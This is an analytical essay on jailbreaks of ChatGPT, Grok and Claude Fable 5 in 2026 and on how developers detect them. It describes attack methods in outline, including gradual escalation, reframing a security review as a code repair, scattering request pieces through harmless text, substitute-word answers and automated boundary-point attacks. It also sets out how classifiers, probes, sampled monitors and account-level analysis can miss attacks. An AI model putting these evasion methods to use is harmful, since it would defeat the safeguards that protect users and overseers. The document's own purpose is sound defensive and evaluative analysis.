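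The first case began on January 1, when Mindgard found a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised images of invented and real people. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that the company told OpenAI on January 28 and published its findings on February 19. The method started with relatively mild images and moved to more explicit ones in small steps. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem, but Malwarebytes reports that Mindgard changed the prompt slightly and continued to get images that should have been blocked.

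The second case arose from the accident on X. *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reports that Mindgard tested the widely shared prompt in early May and found that changing a word or two led ChatGPT to produce images of sexual abuse and torture. The altered prompt left the content open and suggested that the usual restrictions did not apply. Because it didn't ask for any of these subjects, a classifier that looks for forbidden subjects in the request might have found nothing to block. The check on the finished image should have been harder to avoid, because the image showed the violence.

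Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May. The BBC investigated, and by June 18 other outlets had covered the story, including The News International, whose article *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) identified the version as GPT-5.4. OpenAI told the BBC that it used several safeguards against such images. Malwarebytes says OpenAI had apparently not answered Mindgard's report when Mindgard first published its findings.

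On July 14, Mindgard wrote that only a minor variation of the prompt had been needed to produce the same behaviour in a further test. It inferred that OpenAI had added a "pretty simple classifier" without changing the model's tendency to produce such images. The jailbreak was reported, apparently fixed and then revived with a small change, which resembles what Shen and colleagues found in November 2023, although this model was far more capable.

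The inference may be right, but Mindgard could see only prompts and images, and it gave no count of its attempts. Chance can produce the same sequence without any patch. Suppose a prompt works 30% of the time. If a tester tries it three times, all three attempts will fail 34% of the time, and the tester may conclude that the developer has blocked it. If the tester then makes a small change that has no effect and tries five more times, at least one attempt will succeed 83% of the time. The whole sequence therefore has about a 29% chance of occurring. To rule this out, a tester would have to run the old and new wordings many times each, preferably both before and after the patch.

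In the January case, OpenAI itself said it had made a repair, so there is less doubt that a patch existed. The later success shows that the patch missed at least one variant. The share of variants it blocked is unclear, because Mindgard didn't publish the changes that failed.

On June 11, Mindgard found that the prompt from the second case also worked on Grok, the chatbot connected to X. It reported this the next day and received an automated reply. Grok's images were more stylised than ChatGPT's. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, suggested that the models might have learned from different material, but Mindgard could not inspect their training data.

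Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when journalists tried a prompt from Mindgard, which had also given them a video of the prompt still working. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

Both accounts can be true. If the prompt works one time in ten, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, while someone who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of getting at least one image. A few refusals are therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak has stopped working. But this also makes a claim like Mindgard's hard to disprove unless it includes an estimate of how often the prompt works.

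### Grok after the restrictions of January 2026

Journalists had already tested Grok more systematically that winter. In the days around New Year 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of people, including minors, when users on X requested them. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on January 2 that the French government had called some of this content clearly illegal. X later announced new limits on what Grok could post publicly.

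Nine reporters then tested Grok and found that it still made sexualised images, even when they warned that the people shown had not consented, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (February 3, 2026). Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok made sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, five days later.

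The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the change could easily be chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The prompts may also have differed between the two rounds. Grok still produced such images often, and because refusals were counted too, the results are much easier to interpret than a collection of successful examples.

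The limits reduced the number of sexualised images that Grok's public account produced, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, but users could still get them from the chatbot in private. MediaNama, an Indian news site, found that the public account still undressed women in photographs that users supplied. X had restricted image editing to paying users, but the restriction did not work consistently across their accounts.

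Grok's failure was different from ChatGPT's. Mindgard had to find wording that hid its purpose from ChatGPT, whereas the reporters told Grok that the subjects objected. X had restricted one way of reaching the image generator but left another open, so users had less need for a new jailbreak variant.

Grok accepted plain requests, but Particle.news reports that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable ones, so this case doesn't show that such requests are impossible to block. All three companies' systems may still have jailbreaks, and people had recently made bikini images with Google's and OpenAI's tools.

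According to Malwarebytes, the nonprofit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 images that Grok had produced, and classed 53% of the images as explicit. This percentage shows that explicit images made up a large part of what people got from Grok on X, which the reporters' 98 prompts could not have shown. It is not an attack success rate, because requests that Grok refused added no images to the collection.

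### Selection in published jailbreaks

A single verified jailbreak proves that a system can fail. If it comes after a patch, it also proves that the patch was incomplete. A developer can use it to reproduce the failure and look for its cause. Estimating how often the system fails, or whether it is improving, also requires records of unsuccessful attempts.

Suppose 1,000 customers each try a different trick on the bookshop's chatbot, and ten learn who the murderer is. Those ten post their tricks on a forum, and the other 990 post nothing. A visitor to the forum sees ten successful tricks, and would see the same ten if only ten customers had tried and all had succeeded. Readers therefore can't tell from the published record whether a chatbot leaks 1% of the time or every time.

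The number of new tricks on the forum also can't show that the chatbot has improved. If the owner makes the chatbot ten times as hard to jailbreak but ten times as many customers try, they will still post ten new tricks. New jailbreaks can keep appearing even when guardrails have become much stronger, as AISI's measurements suggest some have.

Some of the ten tricks may not work reliably. A customer whose trick worked once by luck can't know that without trying it again, and may post it anyway. When it fails for other people, they may assume that the owner has patched it. This is one reason to retest jailbreaks before counting them. When Shen and colleagues did so on the March version of GPT-3.5, 15 of the 55 prompts from large families worked more than 95% of the time, but 18 worked no more than 80% of the time. Their average success rate of 68.5% covers only jailbreaks that people had chosen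 to share, so the rate for everything that users tried was probably lower.

Security companies have their own reasons to be selective about what they report. Mindgard sells AI security testing, and in its account of the image jailbreak it says that organisations need independent red-teaming. Such a firm gains from reporting a striking success and has little to gain from reporting refusals. It may also show the worst images it obtained rather than typical ones. Malwarebytes, which repeated Mindgard's findings, also sells security products.

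Most coverage of the ChatGPT jailbreak depends on Mindgard's tests, so the number of articles adds little evidence about how easily other people could have repeated it. This doesn't mean that the images were false. The BBC looked into the case, and Axios reviewed the prompt and reported its own failed attempts alongside Mindgard's success.

Developers have the opposite incentive, because they gain if the public believes a jailbreak no longer works. A company's claim that it has several safeguards, or that it has fixed a problem, is easier to check if the company lists which versions of the prompt it tried after the fix and how many still worked.

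Published records can also make guardrails look stronger than they are, because people who want a jailbreak to keep working have a reason to hide it. Shen and colleagues found one family of prompts that took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly so that developers wouldn't detect them.

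Closing a public forum can make jailbreaks harder to track. Reddit has banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025). Shen and colleagues had collected 225 jailbreaks there. The ban makes it harder for casual users to find a working prompt, which may prevent some harm, but people who move to private groups can keep sharing prompts where researchers and developers are less likely to see them.

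## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone until July 1. Published jailbreaks usually come with little record of what testers tried beforehand or what the developer changed afterwards. Anthropic, government officials and an outside security expert all gave accounts of this one, but they disagreed about whether it was a jailbreak.

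### Testing and launch

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer guardrails. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It gave Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic intended Fable 5 for the general public, so in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on guardrails.

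Classifiers screened requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. When a classifier blocked a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. As a safety margin, the company also blocked a much wider range of probably harmless requests than in any earlier launch.

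According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams attacked these guardrails for thousands of hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. ITPro quotes the company's claim that a bug bounty alone accounted for over 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 hours is still consistent with a rate of up to one universal jailbreak per 333 hours, so 1,000 equally skilled users who each tried for an hour after the launch might find three.

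The testing did find narrower jailbreaks, such as the one AISI used to get single answers about cyberattacks. Anthropic acknowledged that every guardrail in the industry has such weaknesses. It aimed to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and detect successful attacks quickly. To help with detection, it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days.

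### A public claim and Amazon's report

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described using several AI agents and posted screenshots as evidence. The claimed results included information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives.

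Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of these answers, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers in place. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its guardrails to obtain dangerous content.

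Part of this dispute is about the word "jailbreak". Refusal training is a guardrail, so talking a model out of a refusal gets past one layer of protection. But Anthropic reserved the word for methods that get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Outsiders have a harder time settling the factual part, because Pliny's evidence was screenshots and Anthropic's was its own usage records. The automatic switch to Opus 4.8 might explain the answers that came from another model.

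Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a different technique. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert to have done so. By her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused the task when they called it a security review but did it when they called it a repair.

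The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

### Why repairs look like attacks

It is hard for a classifier to allow repairs and block attacks because both start with the same work. Suppose a program stores a customer's name in a space meant for 64 characters and never checks the length. To repair it, a programmer must first notice the missing check. Anyone who compares the repaired version with the original can then see where the flaw was. A careful programmer also writes a test that enters a 65-character name and confirms that the new version rejects it. On a computer that still runs the old version, the same test triggers the flaw. This gives an attacker a starting point, though turning a crash into control of the computer may take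 much more skill.

The bookshop's chatbot would have the same difficulty if a customer pasted in a plot summary that named the wrong murderer and asked it to correct any mistakes. The corrected summary would reveal the murderer, even though the customer never asked who it was.

The facts that separate a defender from an attacker are often outside the conversation. They may include who maintains the code, or whether the person will publish the repair or use the flaw against someone who hasn't installed it. Two people with opposite plans can send the same text, and a classifier that reads only that text has to treat them alike. More training examples can't fix this, because the text doesn't reveal the sender's plans. They can help with requests that do differ, such as a request to combine several flaws into one attack, which Anthropic classes as clearly harmful.

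Even when attackers' requests look slightly different from honest ones, most blocked requests may be honest because attackers are rare. Suppose one repair request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches 99% of those requests while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 990 from attackers and 49,950 honest ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are honest.

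Anthropic took a cautious approach, classing vulnerability discovery as ambiguous work and setting its classifiers to block it. Under that policy, Fable 5 correctly refused the security review but should not have found the flaws during the repair. Moussouris took nearly the opposite view. Because defenders have to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, she considered the repair the model's most valuable contribution to security and thought the wording used to obtain it did not bypass any guardrails.

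### The directive of June 12

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call on Friday to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. Both accounts may be accurate, since the official was describing conversations from earlier that day.

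The written directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

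Anthropic complied but objected. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no leading developer could release a new model if regulators applied the same standard to everyone.

### How dangerous the technique was

Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the standard Mythos had set. This is the best reason to treat a jailbreak of Fable 5 differently from the same jailbreak of a weaker model. Fable 5's guardrails restricted public access to the abilities of Mythos, and officials who had just learned of one gap in them could not know what other abilities it might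 expose.

They also objected to Anthropic's response. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the directive would never have happened if, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated, the company had moved to fix it or pause access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a *Politico* account in which officials felt that Amazon's findings were enough to raise national security concerns, whatever Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them.

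Anthropic's main defence was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals supported this argument in an open letter. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the letter, and the signatories included people at Google, Nvidia and Adobe. They wrote that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so, and that withdrawing them took a useful tool away from defenders. Moussouris, who also signed, noted that the other signatories had not yet read Amazon's report, so their support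 is better evidence of what security work requires than of what the researchers had found.

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that other models could produce the results in the report, but weaker evidence about the most the technique could achieve. The flaws in the test code were either already public or planted by the researchers. Given the same kind of repair request for new code, a more capable model might find subtle flaws that weaker models would miss. Measuring that risk would require trying the technique on harder code and comparing Fable 5 with its rivals there.

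Whether the jailbreak was narrow depends partly on whether one counts successful prompts or kinds of work. It worked on several pieces of code, but those prompts all asked for one kind of work. Kahn points out that the jailbreak, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, which is to find several flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Nothing in the published accounts comes close to FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

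Anthropic classed the technique as "minor", an even milder category than narrow harmful jailbreaks. The category covers jailbreaks that reach only the safety margin or, sometimes, ambiguous work, and Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 in it. This is consistent with its earlier decision to class finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous. But the one exploit demonstration is harder to describe as harmless work, even if every other model could write it.

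### The demand for complete resistance

On June 15, Anthropic's staff met officials from the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and repeated that the government was overstating the danger. The administration's position had hardened by June 18, according to Zhang's (张) *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, a Chinese-language report on the negotiations. Officials said that Anthropic had to solve the problem before it could release Fable 5 again, and should stop arguing about how serious it was. The National Security Agency (NSA) had concluded that users could get around the guardrails on Mythos's cybersecurity, chemistry and biology abilities.

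Zhang describes the government's aim as a model with no jailbreaks, and reports that independent experts increasingly doubted anyone could build one. They saw guardrails as temporary defences that skilled users, or future AI models, would eventually get past. If the demand was meant literally, testing also could not have shown that a model met it.

Officials also wanted Anthropic to keep testing all its most advanced models, look for jailbreaks itself and report them to the government. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing body, said they did not have enough people to track every possible jailbreak of every model. A company can meet this part of the demand, and it has better access to its own systems than anyone else.

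CNAS gives a practical reason for the experts' doubts, besides the theoretical arguments about learned boundaries. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak against its latest classifier method in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The next month, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that uses only a system's visible responses. It starts with distorted versions of forbidden requests, a few of which get through, and uses the share that get through as a score. It then reduces the distortion step by step while adjusting the attack to keep the score up. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

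In an attack of this kind, the attacker learns from each refusal. Fable 5's notices help honest users understand why a weaker model has answered, but an attacker can also use them to learn which requests the classifier caught. Anthropic could hide the notices, though an attacker might still detect the change in answer quality.

CNAS nevertheless concluded that developers can make attacks much harder, and that governments should judge each jailbreak by the risk it creates. The administration ended up taking a similar approach. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce. Anthropic had patched the model against one jailbreak technique and promised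 the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. When it announced the return, it repeated that a model without jailbreaks was probably impossible.

### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic repaired the guardrails with a new safety classifier, which it trained while working closely with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small share of cases Fable 5 may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the guardrails before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

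The 99% figure applies to the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for variants, such as other ordinary programming tasks that can't be done without finding the flaw. Nobody has shown that the 16-fold gap between familiar and unfamiliar variants in Peng and colleagues' experiments also holds for Fable 5. If it did, a classifier that let through 1% of attempts with the reported technique would let through 16% of attempts with unfamiliar variants, and an attacker would need only four independent tries for an even chance of success, instead of 69.

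Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour in the report, so it may respond to the search for flaws however the user describes the task. A classifier trained that way should catch more variants than one that looks for particular words. It should also flag more honest programmers, because they routinely search for flaws in their work.

Anthropic confirmed that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company promised to reduce these mistakes but did not publish the size of the increase. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported the same trade-off on the day of the return. Measuring the increase properly would require testing the classifier on requests to repair code that has no security flaw, as well as requests from people who maintain code that has one.

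Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The 99% figure counts against the first prediction, at least for the reported technique, but the second has held up better. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5 and would therefore have to rely on the restricted model. She also expected other US developers, seeking to avoid similar treatment, to make their guardrails too sensitive.

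The switch to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm to defenders, since a blocked programmer still gets an answer from a capable model. But it also makes the patch less effective. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found, so an attacker with equally simple targets may lose very little when the classifier blocks a request. The patch matters more for difficult targets, where Fable 5 might find vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 would miss.

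Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks even with the classifier in place. It opened a HackerOne programme for researchers to report them and began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### An automated retest

Later in 2026, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking model disguised each request, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that in the attacks all three models faced, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1.

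The newest model therefore did worst, but the results for the two Fable models are not directly comparable. A different model attacked Fable 5.1, and Franco did not rerun the Fable 5 tests with that attacker. Fable 5 also returned an answer to only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply can't count as harmful.

Among attempts that got an answer, attacks in which the attacker revises prompts after seeing the replies succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, a much smaller gap than among all attempts. The gap remained large for single prompts that rely on persuasion, which succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Some of Fable 5's resistance therefore came from declining to answer at all, but its advantage against persuasion needs another explanation.

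The retest does not test the June patch, because Franco did not try Amazon's technique or compare Fable 5 before and after the new classifier. The study also did not model all the filters and monitoring that a commercial service may use, and most of its ten categories lie outside cybersecurity. On cybersecurity requests, the attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time against Fable 5, 1.17% against Fable 5.1, and 9.24% against Opus 4.8.

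Although Fable 5.1 got worse in some areas, it improved on requests that threatened children's safety, where attacks that revised their prompts succeeded 5.5% of the time, down from 10.2% against Fable 5. Franco therefore recommends testing each new version separately in each category of harm, since a good result for one release may not carry over to the next.

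## Detecting new jailbreaks in live use

Some people who find new jailbreaks in Fable 5 will report them, but others will use them quietly. To find the unreported ones, the developer has to search its own service's traffic, where a successful jailbreak can look like any other conversation in which the user asked for something, the model answered, and nobody complained.

### Classifiers on live traffic

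A classifier that blocks requests can also serve as a monitor if the developer keeps a record of what it flags. Anthropic opened its first Constitutional Classifiers system to public attack in February 2025. It used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer as it appeared.

Testers later found two weaknesses in this design. They could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text, so that the request classifier did not recognise it. They could also have the model reply in substitute words, a simple version of Glukhov and colleagues' encoded answers. In the bookshop, a customer might first agree with the chatbot on a flower name for each suspect. Anyone who then saw only the reply "It was the tulip" would not know that it named the culprit.

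These disguises make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. When Anthropic applied two of them to a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

In January 2026 the company described a replacement, Constitutional Classifiers++, that reads each answer together with the request. It starts with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that uses the main model's own activations. For each token, the probe calculates

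score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations from the model's layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A running average of the scores prevents one odd token from setting off an alarm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic estimates that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

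If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores. It blocks the answer only if the combined score is high enough, so the probe can raise many false alarms without causing the system to refuse many harmless requests. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

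The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
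| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the security gain is less certain because testers found few serious jailbreaks in any of the designs. If the newest design were only as strong as the first-row design, testers would still find at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as the third-row design, they would do so 48% of the time. Expert testers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

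The 0.05% is a share of traffic, not an error rate. Anthropic did not report how many of the flagged requests were harmless. It also can't know how many harmful requests the system missed, because nobody has read and labelled all the live traffic.

OpenAI also uses two tiers to monitor biology content, according to Anthropic's paper. A fast classifier first checks only whether the text is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, checks for jailbreaks directly. A topic check may be easier to build, but users could get past it by disguising the topic.

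### Rare jailbreaks and false alarms

Because attackers are rare, most of a monitor's flags are false alarms, as with the classifier for repair requests. A second check can remove many of them. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million conversations are jailbreaks, and a monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 0.1% of the rest. A slower second check runs only on the flagged conversations, and keeps 90% of the jailbreaks and 1% of the false alarms.

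| Stage | Jailbreaks | Harmless conversations | Share that are jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the monitor | 950 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |

The monitor raises about 101,000 flags, and fewer than one in 100 is real. The second check leaves about 1,855, and nearly half are real. If a person needs five minutes to judge each flag, the second check cuts the review time from about 8,400 hours to about 155.

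This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, meaning that the harmless conversations the monitor wrongly flagged are no harder for the second check than any others. That is probably not quite true, because a toxicologist's question about poisons may trigger both checks for the same reason. If the second check keeps 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 20,000 harmless conversations remain, and only 4% of the remaining flags are correct.

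Anthropic compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less closely correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers. These results suggest that a second check is more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence from the first, because the two are then less likely to make the same errors.

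A second check can also discard too many real cases. Anthropic uses offline monitors to look for misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user or sabotaging a task, by the AI models its own staff use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report of August 2026, notes that a second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases lost most of the true ones. Suppose a second check in the example cut false alarms by that much and kept 40% of the flagged jailbreaks. It would leave 380 real flags and about 540 false ones, so 41% of flags would be real. That share is almost as good as before, but the developer would miss 620 of the 1,000 jailbreaks instead of 145.

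Developers can save money by running a slow monitor on only a sample of traffic. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of the company's internal monitors checks 25% of the potentially serious actions that AI agents take in common coding tools, but only 0.2% of some other traffic. At 25%, a behaviour that occurs three times has a better than even chance of appearing in the sample. At 0.2%, it would have to occur about 350 times. Sampling at such a low rate can therefore reveal a widely used jailbreak but will probably miss one that a single attacker uses a few times.

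### Analysis across an account

One conversation may contain too little evidence to judge whether a user is an attacker. Suppose a weak warning sign appears in 10% of an attacker's conversations and 1% of an honest user's. Acting on every appearance would mostly disturb honest users. But over 30 conversations, an attacker has a 59% chance of showing the sign in at least three, while an honest user has a 0.3% chance. Requiring three appearances in 30 conversations therefore raises the ratio between the two rates from 10 to almost 180.

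The calculation treats each conversation as independent, but real users have habits. A security engineer, for example, may show the same warning sign every day for a legitimate reason. Analysis across an account is more useful if it also considers how the requests fit together. Considering them together gives the best chance of detecting a mosaic prompt, whose pieces are each harmless on their own.

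To analyse an account over time, a developer must keep some record of it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and immediately discarding it isn't enough. The company gives this as the reason for the 30-day retention rule it introduced with Fable 5. rud.is reports that Anthropic has also seen attackers use stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

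Many business customers objected, especially in regulated industries. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months after the launch. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

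This arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key. It seems less suited to cases where the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the flags. Anthropic planned to introduce the system gradually from autumn 2026 and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready. By the company's own argument, it could not effectively detect misuse spread across those customers' sessions in the meantime.

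OpenAI took a similar approach with Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, which looks for patterns across related interactions. Its existing safety checks for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction alone, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* explains that under the new system, conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a limited safety signal, not the prompts or answers.

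OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention on particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in advance, and its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has said it uses both automated systems and human reviewers for other traffic.

Monitoring finds real misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its guardrails. But a list of detected operations can't be used to work out what share of misuse the monitors catch, because it leaves out the misuse they missed.

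### Grouping conversations with Clio

The monitors described so far look for harms that someone has already defined. A new jailbreak may produce a kind of harm that nobody has defined, or a known kind that the classifiers don't recognise. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups similar conversations so that staff can look for patterns without knowing in advance what they are.

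Clio first has a language model summarise some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user requested. It then converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to sort the conversations into groups. A language model then writes a title and description for each group, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy from broad topics to narrow ones. Staff can colour a map of the groups by size, rate of growth or safety score, and investigate anything unusual.

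To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how well it finds jailbreaks. The researchers estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

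At that price, a developer could group all 101,000 flags in the earlier example for about $49. Staff could then review whole groups instead of reading every flag. They might dismiss a large group of requests for help with job applications and look closely at a small group in which many accounts use the same strange wording.

Clio found many accounts using the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Staff investigated, found that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Clio also found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam network. Some of the coordinated accounts used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

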